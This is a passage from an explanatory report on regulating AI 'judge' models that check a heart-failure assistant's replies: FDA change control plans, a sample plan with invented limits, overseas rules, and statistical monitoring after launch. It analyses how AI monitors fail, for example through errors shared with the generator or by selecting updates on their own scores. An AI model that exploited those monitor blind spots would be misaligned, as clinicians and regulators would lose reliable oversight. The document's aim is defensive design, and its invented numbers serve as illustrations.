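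*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports an exploratory randomized trial of a version of Woebot, a mental health app. The generative version screened what users wrote and reviewed the model's output before showing it to them. Because the generator and its checks were tested together, comparing the two groups can't separate their effects. A trial would have to give both groups the same generator to separate them.

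### Whether people rely more on checked advice

Patients may be less inclined to question a reply if they know that a second AI has checked it. No trial seems to have tested this directly, but several experiments on related questions give reason to worry.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanation next to an AI's answer relied on the answer more and were worse at detecting its errors. They trusted the explanation no more than other supporting material, such as the source document, but they trusted the AI that wrote the answer more. A "checked" label might have the same effect, even on patients who think little of the label itself.

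Telling people to be careful isn't a reliable remedy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment with 400 participants that tested a standing disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging reliance. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the AI. Professionals also misjudge AI advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

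Whether extra reliance would cancel the benefit of a judge depends on how many of the unsafe replies it catches. Suppose that 40% of patients follow unsafe advice when it has no label, and that a label doubles this to 80%. Without a judge, 200 patients receive unsafe replies and 80 follow them. With the heart failure judge and the label, 20 receive unsafe replies and 16 follow them. But if a judge caught only half of the unsafe drafts, 100 patients would receive unsafe replies and 80 would follow them, the same number as without a judge.

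A manufacturer could measure this by asking volunteers to read invented messages and replies, including some unsafe replies, and showing the label to a random half of the volunteers. If the label makes people much more likely to follow unsafe advice, the manufacturer should leave it out of the product.

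## Writing a change control plan for a judge

An AI judge that passes its tests won't stay the same for long, because cardiologists will revise the list of warning signs, nurses will complain about false alarms, and the company that supplies the underlying model will eventually retire it. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new marketing submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and most changes to a judge could. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get permission for some of these changes in advance.

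### The legal basis and how common plans are

The FDA described the idea in 2019 and, according to Covington, authorized the first plans as early as 2020. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis on December 29, 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer with an authorized plan can make changes consistent with it without a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval. The FDA can also authorize plans through the De Novo route. It may require a plan to include labeling, performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended.

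The FDA's advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance that the agency first issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A summary of the reissued version by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same structure as the 2024 text. The recommendations aren't binding, but departing from an authorized plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could respond with seizure or an injunction.

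Plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), and each one is tied to the version of the device that the agency authorized. A manufacturer that significantly changes the device in a way the plan doesn't cover has to establish the plan again. Baumhardt (2025) adds in *Small Change* that a manufacturer can use a Special 510(k), a shorter route for changes to its own device, to revise a plan but not to establish one.

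Most manufacturers of AI medical devices don't write a change control plan. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a plan takes substantial work before launch and may not make later changes any faster. The case for a plan is stronger for a judge than for most devices, because a judge usually runs on another company's model and its manufacturer doesn't control when that model changes.

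### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It also wants to know how often updates will come, whether software or staff will make them, and whether every clinic will get the same version.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, evaluate and release the model. It sets acceptance criteria for each change in advance. If an update fails these criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and doesn't release the update.

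The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. For a judge, this prevents sensitivity from falling from 90% to 70% through a series of updates that are each only slightly worse than the last. Similarly, Section 515C requires a manufacturer that uses a device with a plan as its predicate to compare the new product with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan.

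The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. This matters for a judge because changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. For example, lowering the cut-off slightly might let through only a few more unsafe drafts from the current generator, but many from a new generator whose unsafe drafts score just above the new cut-off.

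The FDA is therefore authorizing a method for making future versions rather than each version. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy claims about retrained models should apply to the training recipe, because one version's accuracy doesn't establish the next one's. A manufacturer that retrains its judge has to test each new version, even if the recipe hasn't changed.

The company that makes Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, updated it under a change control plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the company had to show that the new version was non-inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients. A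 judge's manufacturer could adopt the same requirements, but it would also have to decide who supplies the right answers.

### Reference standards and sequestered data

The FDA mostly asks questions about the reference standard. It asks how many clinicians set the standard, what qualifications and information they had, and how they settled disagreements. It also asks whether any part of the process is automated and whether the standard for the update differs from the one used for the original authorization.

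The agency also asks whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. This is the most important question on the list for a judge. The same heart failure judge, whose true sensitivity was 90%, scored 46% against a panel whose errors were independent and 100% against one whose errors it shared.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan covers the retraining, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission. By the same reasoning, if a judge's plan specifies three clinicians as the reference standard, the manufacturer can't replace one of them with a language model without a new submission, however well the model agrees with the other two.

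The FDA defines sequestered test data as data that the manufacturer can't access for development, and it prefers that they come from several sites that supplied no training data. The agency asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about the data. The guidance sets no minimum number of clinicians or cases. As Abou Mrad and colleagues note, it also sets no validation thresholds for language-model judges.

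### Which changes to a judge a plan could cover

A planned change has to keep the device within its intended use and, generally, within its indications. It should also maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. The FDA's examples don't include an AI judge, so the table below is an interpretation.

| Change | A plan could probably cover | Probably needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Moving the cut-off within a stated range | Moving it outside that range |
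| Rubric | Rewording that leaves both blocking rules intact | Dropping a rule, or adding one that the plan doesn't list |
| Clinical guideline | New warning signs or weight limits from a named guideline | A guideline that lets patients adjust their own diuretic dose |
| Underlying model | A later version of the same supplier's model | A different kind of system |
| Generator | An update to the assistant's own generator, tested together with the judge | A generator with new functions |
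| Patient group | Better performance for Spanish-speaking adults with heart failure | Children, or adults with another disease |

The closest precedent for a new **threshold** is the FDA's example of an intensive care alarm. Its manufacturer retrains the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error, but moving a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. Suppose a stricter threshold raises the heart failure judge's sensitivity from 90% to 95% and lowers its specificity from 95% to 90%. At 1,000 messages a day, the judge misses one unsafe draft instead of two, but the nurse receives 117 blocked drafts instead of 67. If she can't answer them all within an hour, the product no longer works as its intended-use statement describes. The plan therefore needs a limit on blocked drafts as well as on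 misses.

Changes to the **rubric** that look minor may have large effects. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three AI scribes, which write notes of medical consultations. When the auditors changed only the judge's instructions, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A plan should include rewording only if every rewording triggers a full test.

A new rule against unsafe advice on fluids would make patients safer, but it would expand the judge's function. In another FDA example, a manufacturer has software that detects misplaced feeding tubes and trains it to detect collapsed lungs too. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan didn't include that function. The manufacturer of the heart failure judge already knows about the gap, so it should put the rule in its original submission.

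A new **clinical guideline** changes the right answers. If cardiologists lower the weight-gain threshold for same-day contact, some drafts that the panel labeled acceptable last year become unsafe. The judge's sensitivity falls the day the guideline appears, even though the judge hasn't changed. The change control plan should name the guideline, limit the kinds of revision the plan covers, and require the panel to relabel the affected cases. Until an updated judge passes its test, a fixed rule can send the nurse messages about weight gains between the old and new thresholds.

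A change to the **underlying model** is hard to include in the plan because the FDA wants changes described specifically, and nobody can describe a model that doesn't exist yet. The manufacturer can specify the tests that the next model must pass, but that may not be enough. According to DHInsights, the FDA asks in its August 2026 discussion paper what should happen when a manufacturer can't fully specify future modifications in advance.

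The FDA accepts plans to retrain a device so that it performs better for some of the patients it already covers, but not plans to extend it to patients outside the intended population. In an example about skin lesions, a manufacturer wants to offer patients software that the FDA authorized for doctors. This requires a new submission because the plan didn't address the new risks. A plan also couldn't cover switching a judge from sorting drafts for a nurse to sending them straight to patients.

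### How a new generator voids the judge's validation

A judge's sensitivity depends on the mix of errors it is tested on. The heart failure judge catches 98% of obvious errors and 58% of subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity is 90% only because four in five of the current generator's unsafe drafts contain obvious errors. A different generator changes the mix and may also make kinds of errors that nobody has tested the judge on.

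Suppose a new version of the generator makes far fewer obvious errors, and unsafe drafts fall from 200 to 60 per 10,000. Of those 60, 20 are obviously unsafe and 40 are subtly unsafe. The unchanged judge catches about 43 of them, so its sensitivity drops to 71%. But patients receive about 17 unsafe replies instead of 20, because the generator has improved.

A plan that required 90% sensitivity after every generator update would reject this improvement. But if the plan treated the judge as validated because nobody had changed it, it would accept the earlier bad update, in which the judge catches only half of 300 unsafe drafts and 150 reach patients. The plan should therefore assess a generator update by how many unsafe replies the combined system sends to patients. The manufacturer should still report the judge's new sensitivity, since a low figure means the clinic is relying heavily on the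 generator.

In the heart failure assistant, the generator and the judge are parts of one device, so one plan can cover both. If the clinic bought the judge separately, the company that updates the generator might not know the judge exists.

### When the supplier changes the model

Both models may come from suppliers that update them on their own schedule. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a vendor's update to the underlying model creates a new version of the judge, even if the product name stays the same. Lenz sees a gap in the FDA's quality rules. They require new verification after a design change, but a generative product's performance can shift without any discrete change by its manufacturer.

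The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), lists refusals and output formatting among the things a supplier's model may influence. A change in either could disable a judge without making it worse at medicine. A model that starts refusing more requests about drug doses might return no verdict, and one that puts its verdict in a different place might return one the software can't read.

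The FDA hasn't decided how to handle these changes. In its discussion paper, the agency asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate them, and mentions contracts and technical controls. Arnold & Porter reports that the options for changes in general range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect.

A contract should fix the model version, require notice of any change, and keep the old version available while the manufacturer tests the new one. Thirty days would be tight for that testing, because the comparison with a nurse needed 18,850 drafts, which take 19 days to collect and more than 940 clinician-hours to label. The software can also check the model's version identifier before each verdict and send drafts to a nurse if the identifier has changed. To catch model changes that don't change the identifier, manufacturers can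 rerun a standard test every night, as Innolitics proposed in 2024.

If the model changes without warning, the manufacturer should treat the judge as untested. Nurses then read every draft until the new version meets the plan's criteria. Fixed rules can help them find the urgent messages first, but those rules missed 60 unsafe drafts in 10,000 in the earlier comparison, so they can't replace the nurses.

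The FDA's paper also raises the idea of a Foundation Model Device Master File. The supplier of a general-purpose model would voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it, and device manufacturers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Innolitics reports that the file might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, so the manufacturer would still have to prove that its device works.

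A master file could let the FDA see whether the judge and the generator were trained on the same data. That would help, but models from unrelated companies also share errors, so the manufacturer would still have to measure how often the two fail together. The commitments on updates would probably help more, but suppliers may not want to make them, and the FDA acknowledges in its paper that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose".

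### When the judge chooses the update

Many developers will use a judge to decide which version of the generator to release. A change control plan can make this more dangerous, because the manufacturer can then release the version the judge picks without a new submission.

A plan might allow any generator update that doesn't increase the rate at which the judge flags drafts. The bad update would meet that criterion, because the judge flags 635 of its drafts compared with 670 of the current version's, but unsafe replies would rise from 20 to 150. A careful reviewer who considers the FDA's questions about reference standards should reject such a plan, but the guidance doesn't rule out an automated standard.

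Abou Mrad and colleagues want an independent clinical comparison for every judge-driven change. To close this gap, they propose that the manufacturer also run that comparison when a judge has selected an update that falls under an authorized plan. The manufacturer would document it under the modification protocol.

The proposal also covers informal selection, such as when a team tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest judge score. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a prompt meant to make medical models less overconfident. The prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge's scores, but by only 13.1 according to those of a judge from another model family. It also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that looked only at the original judge's safety score would have adopted the prompt.

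The amount of evidence a change needs would depend on how much harm it could do, how many patients it would reach, how closely clinicians supervise the product and how quickly the manufacturer could undo it. A blinded comparison on stored cases might be enough for a narrow, low-risk update, but a broad, high-risk update that is hard to reverse would need a prospective study in the clinic. A model trained on a judge's scores for high-risk, open-ended clinical work would remain investigational until such a study supported its use.

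The FDA has not adopted any of this, and its discussion paper doesn't address what evidence a judge-selected change needs. The obvious objection is that independent evaluation takes too much clinician time. A test with 14,950 drafts takes almost 750 clinician-hours, so a company would need about 39,000 hours a year to release an update every week, compared with 3,000 for four releases a year. Manufacturers would therefore have to combine small updates into a few larger ones. That seems reasonable for a product that writes to patients with heart failure, as long as there is a faster way to withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous.

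### Twenty useless updates

Independent clinicians can't prevent an update from passing by luck. Suppose a manufacturer must show that each update improves on the current version, and a useless update has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the manufacturer tests 20 useless updates, each on separate cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, the same as for the 20 weak prompts in the bench test. The manufacturer would then release a useless update with a test result that wrongly shows an improvement. If that update also costs more or fails in a way the test doesn't measure, patients are worse off.

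The version that scores best will also look better than it is. If 20 versions all have 90% sensitivity and the manufacturer tests each on a different set of 300 unsafe drafts, the highest score will average about 93%. The extra three points are due to chance, so publishing that score would overstate the judge's sensitivity.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each useless update has a 0.25% chance of passing, and the chance that any passes is just under 5%. To keep the usual 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, each test needs a little more than twice as many cases.

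Developers can save resources by running fewer official tests. They can try hundreds of prompts on their own data and let a judge choose among them, as long as they run the sealed test only on the final candidate. Even then, the chance of approving a useless update by luck grows with each release. If eight useless updates are each tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 34%.

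Using the same sealed cases every time doesn't solve the problem, because developers can learn a little from each result about which changes work on those particular cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a sealed set stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions, and that rotating the cases isn't enough by itself. They recommend using cases that play no part in choosing the candidate, or a protocol, fixed in advance, that limits what the developers learn from repeated tests.

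Retests need limits too. Baumhardt explains that under the FDA's guidance a manufacturer may repeat a failed test if the cause was unrelated to the plan. A corrupted data file would be a good reason. But a useless update has almost a 10% chance of passing if it gets two attempts, and a motivated team can usually find something wrong with a test it has failed. Someone outside the company should decide whether the reason for a retest is good enough.

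The statistics become harder when the judge that approves updates is also changing. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a theory for an AI analyst that decides one study after another while its decision procedure changes. The analyst can accept the evidence for an action such as launching a product feature, decline the action, or defer to a human expert. A judge that approves generator updates is in the same position and should also be able to defer.

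### A sample plan

The plan below is for the heart failure judge. Its limits, like the judge's error rates, are invented, and a real plan would have much more detail.

> **Change control plan for the heart failure judge, version 1.0**
>
> **1. Planned changes.** The manufacturer may (a) move the cut-off; (b) reword the prompt and rubric without changing either blocking rule; (c) add warning signs or lower weight limits to match the named national guideline; (d) move to a later version of the same supplier's judge model; and (e) update the generator. Staff make each change and release it to all clinics. The plan allows eight tests in total and no more than four releases a year.
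>
> **2. Exclusions.** The plan does not cover adding new patient groups or messages with photographs, removing a blocking rule, reducing nurse cover, or using AI to label test cases.
>
> **3. Test cases.** For each test, an outside institute collects new cases from clinics that supplied no development data. Three clinicians label them under the original protocol without seeing any judge's verdict. The manufacturer submits one frozen version and receives only the totals.
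>
> **4. Acceptance criteria.** After changes (a) to (d), the judge's sensitivity is no more than 5 points below that of version 1.0 on the same drafts. After any change, the assistant sends at most 40 unsafe replies per 10,000 messages, and the judge blocks at most 90 drafts per 1,000. The test also includes at least 59 drafts that could lead to a death, and the judge blocks all of them. The institute reports results separately for each language and age group listed in the labeling.
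>
> **5. Failure.** The manufacturer records the failure and keeps the current version. The institute decides whether to allow a retest, which counts toward the eight tests.
>
> **6. Rollback.** The manufacturer keeps the previous version ready. It restores that version within four hours if a clinician audit finds unsafe replies above the limit, if a reply that the judge passed contributes to serious harm, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. If the previous version is unavailable, nurses read every draft. The manufacturer does not delay either step because the judge's scores are good.
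>
> **7. Notice to users.** Two weeks before a release, clinics receive the version number, a list of changes, the old and new error rates, and the number of blocked drafts to expect each day. The manufacturer updates the labeling on the day of release and reports any rollback to clinics the same day.

The user notice follows the FDA's labeling recommendations, which also call for a statement that the device has an authorized plan. On rollback, the agency asks only whether the manufacturer will have criteria for returning to an earlier version. The rule that improved judge scores can't delay a rollback comes from Abou Mrad and colleagues, who want clinical performance to determine whether to roll back.

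If the manufacturer allows eight tests and divides the permitted error among them, each comparison of sensitivity needs about 615 unsafe drafts instead of 377.

The most questionable number in the plan is the limit of 40 unsafe replies per 10,000 messages, which is twice the rate of version 1.0. A limit of 30 would protect patients better, but it would require much more testing. If an update's true rate is 20, it takes about 11,000 messages to show with 80% power that the rate is below 40, and about 35,000 to show that it is below 30. At three minutes per message, clinicians would spend 550 hours on the smaller sample and 1,750 on the larger one. A regulator might reasonably insist on the stricter limit for generator updates, which can do the most damage, and accept fewer of them each year.

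### Planned changes in the EU, the UK and Canada

An FDA plan covers only the American market. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the United States leaves decisions about planned changes to each sector's agency, while the European Union regulates such changes to high-risk AI through a law that applies across sectors. Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if its provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first conformity assessment. EU medical device law also applies.

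The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy and keep their performance consistent throughout the product's life, but it doesn't prescribe how to measure accuracy. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A European hospital that rewrote a judge's rubric or connected the judge to a different generator might therefore take on the manufacturer's obligations without intending to.

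The FDA and the British and Canadian regulators jointly published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, as *From Bench to Bedside* recounts, and five principles for change control plans in 2023. The principles are not law, and they don't exempt a British manufacturer from seeking approval for a significant change. Health Canada's guidance of February 2025 goes further by letting a manufacturer include a change control plan in its application for a device license and then make the authorized changes without applying to amend the license.

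## Monitoring the judge in use

A change control plan covers the changes a manufacturer makes on purpose. The heart failure judge can also get worse when the manufacturer hasn't changed it, because the generator starts making different errors, patients start writing about different problems, or the supplier changes something on its servers. Monitoring has to detect the decline and identify the cause, since each cause needs a different fix.

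### A fixed set, fresh audits and a full log

The easiest check is to rerun the judge every night on a fixed set of drafts that clinicians have already labeled. Nobody has to read new drafts, and any change in the verdicts is visible the next morning.

Audits of fresh drafts take more time. Suppose that each week three clinicians read 350 passed replies and 50 blocked drafts, chosen at random and mixed together so that they can't tell which ones the judge passed. If each clinician spends a minute on each draft, the audit takes 20 hours a week in total. A nurse reading all 7,000 of the week's drafts at the same pace would need about 117 hours.

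The clinic can also audit messages likely to be dangerous, such as those from patients who have just left the hospital. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise analyzing these separately from the random sample. They also warn against relying on the cases a judge marks as uncertain, because it can't flag errors it doesn't detect.

The software should log every draft, including the ones the judge rejected, along with the patient's message, the information the judge received, the judge's score and verdict, the cut-off, and the versions of both models. For blocked drafts, it should also record what the nurse did and when. If the manufacturer later discovers that medication lists were arriving a day late, it can find every verdict the delay affected.

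The manufacturer also has to decide in advance what will trigger a response. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a review when a monitored rate crosses its threshold, a known failure comes back, or someone reports serious harm. Suspension needs a stronger reason, such as the judge repeatedly passing a potentially fatal draft in the fixed set that it used to block.

### How many passed replies the auditors have to read

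Of the replies that the heart failure judge passes, 0.21% are unsafe. The number that auditors must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one comes from the formula used for the bench test:

(1 − 0.0021)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The clinic would have to audit about 1,400 replies, which would take four weeks. But it would learn very little from finding one unsafe reply, because a judge that works as expected will let through about three unsafe replies in every 1,400.

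Suppose the unsafe share doubles, so that the auditors should find six a month instead of three. If the clinic sounds an alarm at seven or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of normal months but only a 39% chance of detecting the doubling in any one month.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart does better by carrying evidence over from week to week. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using these charts to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. A version for unsafe passed replies could work like this:

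1. Start at zero.
2. Add 0.69 for each unsafe reply the auditors find. An unsafe reply is twice as likely if the rate has doubled, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.
3. Subtract 0.00215 for each safe reply, but never go below zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the total reaches 3.

By a rough calculation, this chart would take about eight weeks on average to signal a doubling, and would give a false alarm about once every two years. In those eight weeks, the clinic would send about 110 extra unsafe replies. Larger changes would trigger the alarm sooner. The bad generator update described earlier, which lets 150 unsafe replies per 10,000 reach patients, would trigger it in about a week.

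### Drift in the judge, the generator or the patients

When auditors find more unsafe replies, they can use the fixed set to help find the cause. Its drafts and labels stay the same, so changes in the generator or the patients cannot affect the result. If the verdicts change, either the judge or the software that supplies its information has changed.

If the verdicts on the fixed set stay the same, the cause probably lies elsewhere. After the bad generator update, the judge would still block 90% of the unsafe drafts in the fixed set, but the audits would show it catching only half of the new ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues make the same point about an AI scribe. Clinicians might find more notes without follow-up instructions even though the judge's scores don't change, and only their review would reveal the problem.

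To tell whether a change comes from the generator or the patients, the manufacturer needs a second fixed set, this one of patients' messages instead of drafts. The generator answers the same messages each month, and clinicians label the new answers.

| Judge on fixed drafts | Generator on fixed messages | Audits of fresh drafts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts change | No change | More misses or more false alarms | The judge |
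| No change | More unsafe drafts | More unsafe drafts, perhaps more misses | The generator |
| No change | No change | More unsafe drafts, perhaps more misses | The patients |

A clinic that starts accepting patients directly from the hospital might see the pattern in the last row, because their messages mention more warning signs and give the generator more chances to make errors. The same pattern could also mean that the fixed sets lack a kind of error the generator has only recently begun to make. Two causes can also occur together. A new clinical guideline makes some of the old labels wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues caution that the published methods for separating drift in a judge from drift in the system it checks rest mainly on preprints.

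### The 5% alert and other proposed limits

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* recommends an alert when a judge's results on fixed cases move more than 5% from baseline, and a formal review when people override more than a set share of its verdicts, such as 15%. It also recommends recalibrating the judge periodically, for example every quarter.

The review offers no evidence for these figures where it proposes them. None of the 49 studies it covers tested whether a judge's performance stayed stable over time, so they can't have supplied any. The monitoring limits deserve no more confidence than the review's limits for bias tests, which are also unvalidated.

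Whether the 5% alert catches a failing judge depends on what the manufacturer measures. If the fixed set has the same mix of drafts as the clinic and the judge stops blocking unsafe drafts altogether, overall accuracy falls only from 94.9% to 93.1%, which doesn't trigger the alert. If the alert applies to sensitivity instead and the set contains 200 unsafe drafts, a 5-point fall means ten more misses, which is a clear warning. With only 20 unsafe drafts, a single changed verdict moves sensitivity by 5 points.

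The override limit doesn't work well for the heart failure judge. The nurse overrules 73% of its blocks, so the judge would need a formal review on its first day. If the clinic instead counts overrides as a share of all drafts, the rate is 4.9%, and false alarms could triple without triggering a review. Neither measure includes the unsafe replies that the judge passes, because nobody is there to override those decisions.

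Quarterly recalibration is too slow to be the main safeguard. If the judge's sensitivity fell to 50% the day after one recalibration, the clinic would send about 720 extra unsafe replies before the next one. Recalibration also changes the judge, so the manufacturer can do it only within its authorized plan or with a new submission.

### Estimating unsafe drafts from the judge's flags

The audits produce reliable labels for a few hundred of the 7,000 drafts each week. The judge checks every draft, so its verdicts could be used to track how often the generator goes wrong. The formula given earlier for offline grading, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction, converts the heart failure judge's flagged rate of 6.7% into a true rate of 2%.

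That result assumes a specificity of 95%. If specificity has fallen to 94%, the same flagged rate gives (0.067 + 0.94 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.007 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.8%. The estimate would be 3.1% at a specificity of 96% and negative at 93%.

The estimate depends this heavily on specificity because nearly all drafts are acceptable. A change of one percentage point in specificity changes the number of flags by 98 per 10,000 drafts, while the judge correctly blocks only 180. Sensitivity matters much less, since a fall from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only from 2% to 2.3%.

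Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 acceptable drafts, and even then the estimated unsafe rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.1%. The correction also fails for the bad generator update. The judge flags 6.35% of the new drafts, which the formula converts to an unsafe rate of 1.6%, but the true rate is 3%. A manufacturer can use a sudden change in the flag rate as an early warning, but it shouldn't report the corrected figure as the generator's error rate without fresh labels to support it.

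### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines a model's many predictions with a small random sample of human labels. In its simplest form:

estimated rate = judge's flagged rate on all drafts + (clinicians' unsafe rate − judge's flagged rate) on the labeled sample

Suppose the judge flags 6.7% of a quarter's 90,000 drafts. Clinicians label a random sample of 1,000 and find 20 unsafe drafts, or 2.0%, while the judge flagged 6.9% of the same sample. The estimated unsafe rate for the quarter is 6.7 + (2.0 − 6.9), or 1.8%. This is slightly below the clinicians' 2.0% because the sample contained a higher share of flagged drafts than the quarter as a whole.

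Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method doesn't require anyone to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If the judge gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise, but it isn't biased. How much precision the verdicts add depends on how good they are, and for the heart failure judge the simplest form actually loses precision:

| How the manufacturer uses 1,000 human labels | 95% margin of error when the true rate is 2% |
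|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the judge | ±0.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, simplest form | ±1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with less weight on the judge | ±0.8 points |
| 600 passed and 400 blocked drafts, weighted by how common each is | ±0.5 points |

The judge's many false alarms add more noise than its correct blocks remove. Giving its verdicts about a quarter of their full weight fixes this, but works only slightly better than ignoring them. A judge that returns a well-calibrated score instead of a yes or no might do better.

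This judge's verdicts are best used to decide which drafts to label. Unsafe drafts are far more common among the blocked ones, so sampling blocked drafts more heavily gives a better estimate from the same number of labels. The weekly audits already do this, and four weeks of them would also give a margin of about half a point.

### An AI supervisor for the judge

Clinicians' time is the main cost of monitoring, so manufacturers will want AI to do some of the work. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of it, according to Innolitics. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the agency also asks how to evaluate such agents.

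A second model could reduce the number of replies clinicians read to find unsafe ones the judge missed. Suppose it checks the 9,330 replies per 10,000 that the heart failure judge passes, and it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the judge but makes its errors independently. It would flag 18 of the 20 unsafe replies and about 466 safe ones, so clinicians would read about 484 replies instead of 9,330.

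If the supervisor instead tends to miss the same errors as the judge, it might catch only 2 of the 20. A test on all 200 unsafe drafts could hide this, because the supervisor would also catch the 180 that the judge caught. Its sensitivity of 91% would look excellent even though it adds almost nothing to the judge. The manufacturer therefore has to test a supervisor on unsafe drafts that the judge has passed. Those are scarce, and clinicians have to find them without help from either model, so the random audits have to continue even after the supervisor takes over routine checking.

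### Less evidence before launch, more monitoring after

On September 30, 2025, the FDA requested comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. The topics included performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and triggers for reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. Law (2025) reported in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* that the agency was particularly interested in ways to detect, assess and mitigate changes in performance over time.

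The 2026 discussion paper asks whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after launch. The monitoring could include repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift.

Innolitics argues strongly for relying less on studies before launch and more on monitoring afterwards. It says that a study before launch tests one version on one population, often months before anyone uses the product, and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. It also says that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted, and that serious manufacturers will do it anyway. Innolitics has a commercial interest in this position, but its point that a study tests only one version at one time is correct for a judge whose generator keeps changing.

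Hospitals have offered some support too. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a reply to the 2025 request, encouraged the agency to explore simpler 510(k) clearance for manufacturers that submit detailed monitoring plans. The FDA already goes further in a pilot called TEMPO. Participating companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization, according to MedTech Dive, and one provides cognitive behavioral therapy through an AI voice agent.

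Others want monitoring in addition to strong evidence before launch. According to the FDA's summary, its Digital Health Advisory Committee agreed that premarket evaluation should include a proposal for monitoring, which could matter most when little is known about the underlying model. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the committee he wanted strong monitoring and thought some generative devices should be in Class III by default or face new, more rigorous routes to market (FDA's record of the hearing).

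The FDA may also struggle to make the trade work. Medtech Insight's *Postmarket Surveillance Continues To Challenge AI/ML Device Regulators* reports that the agency has not had enough time to monitor AI devices after authorization, which hinders its ability to regulate them. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after launch to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. If the FDA needs new legal authority to enforce monitoring, as Lenz thinks it may, it would be giving up evidence now in return for monitoring it could not yet enforce.

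Suppose the FDA authorizes the heart failure judge after a small test, and its true sensitivity turns out to be 70% instead of 90%. With an audit of 350 passed replies a week, the CUSUM chart would signal after three to four weeks, by which time one clinic would have sent about 90 extra unsafe replies. If the manufacturer launched in 100 clinics with the same size audit, the total would be about 9,000, but making the audit a hundred times larger would keep it near 90. A regulator that authorizes a judge after a small test should therefore require the audits to grow with the product, or limit the launch to a few clinics.

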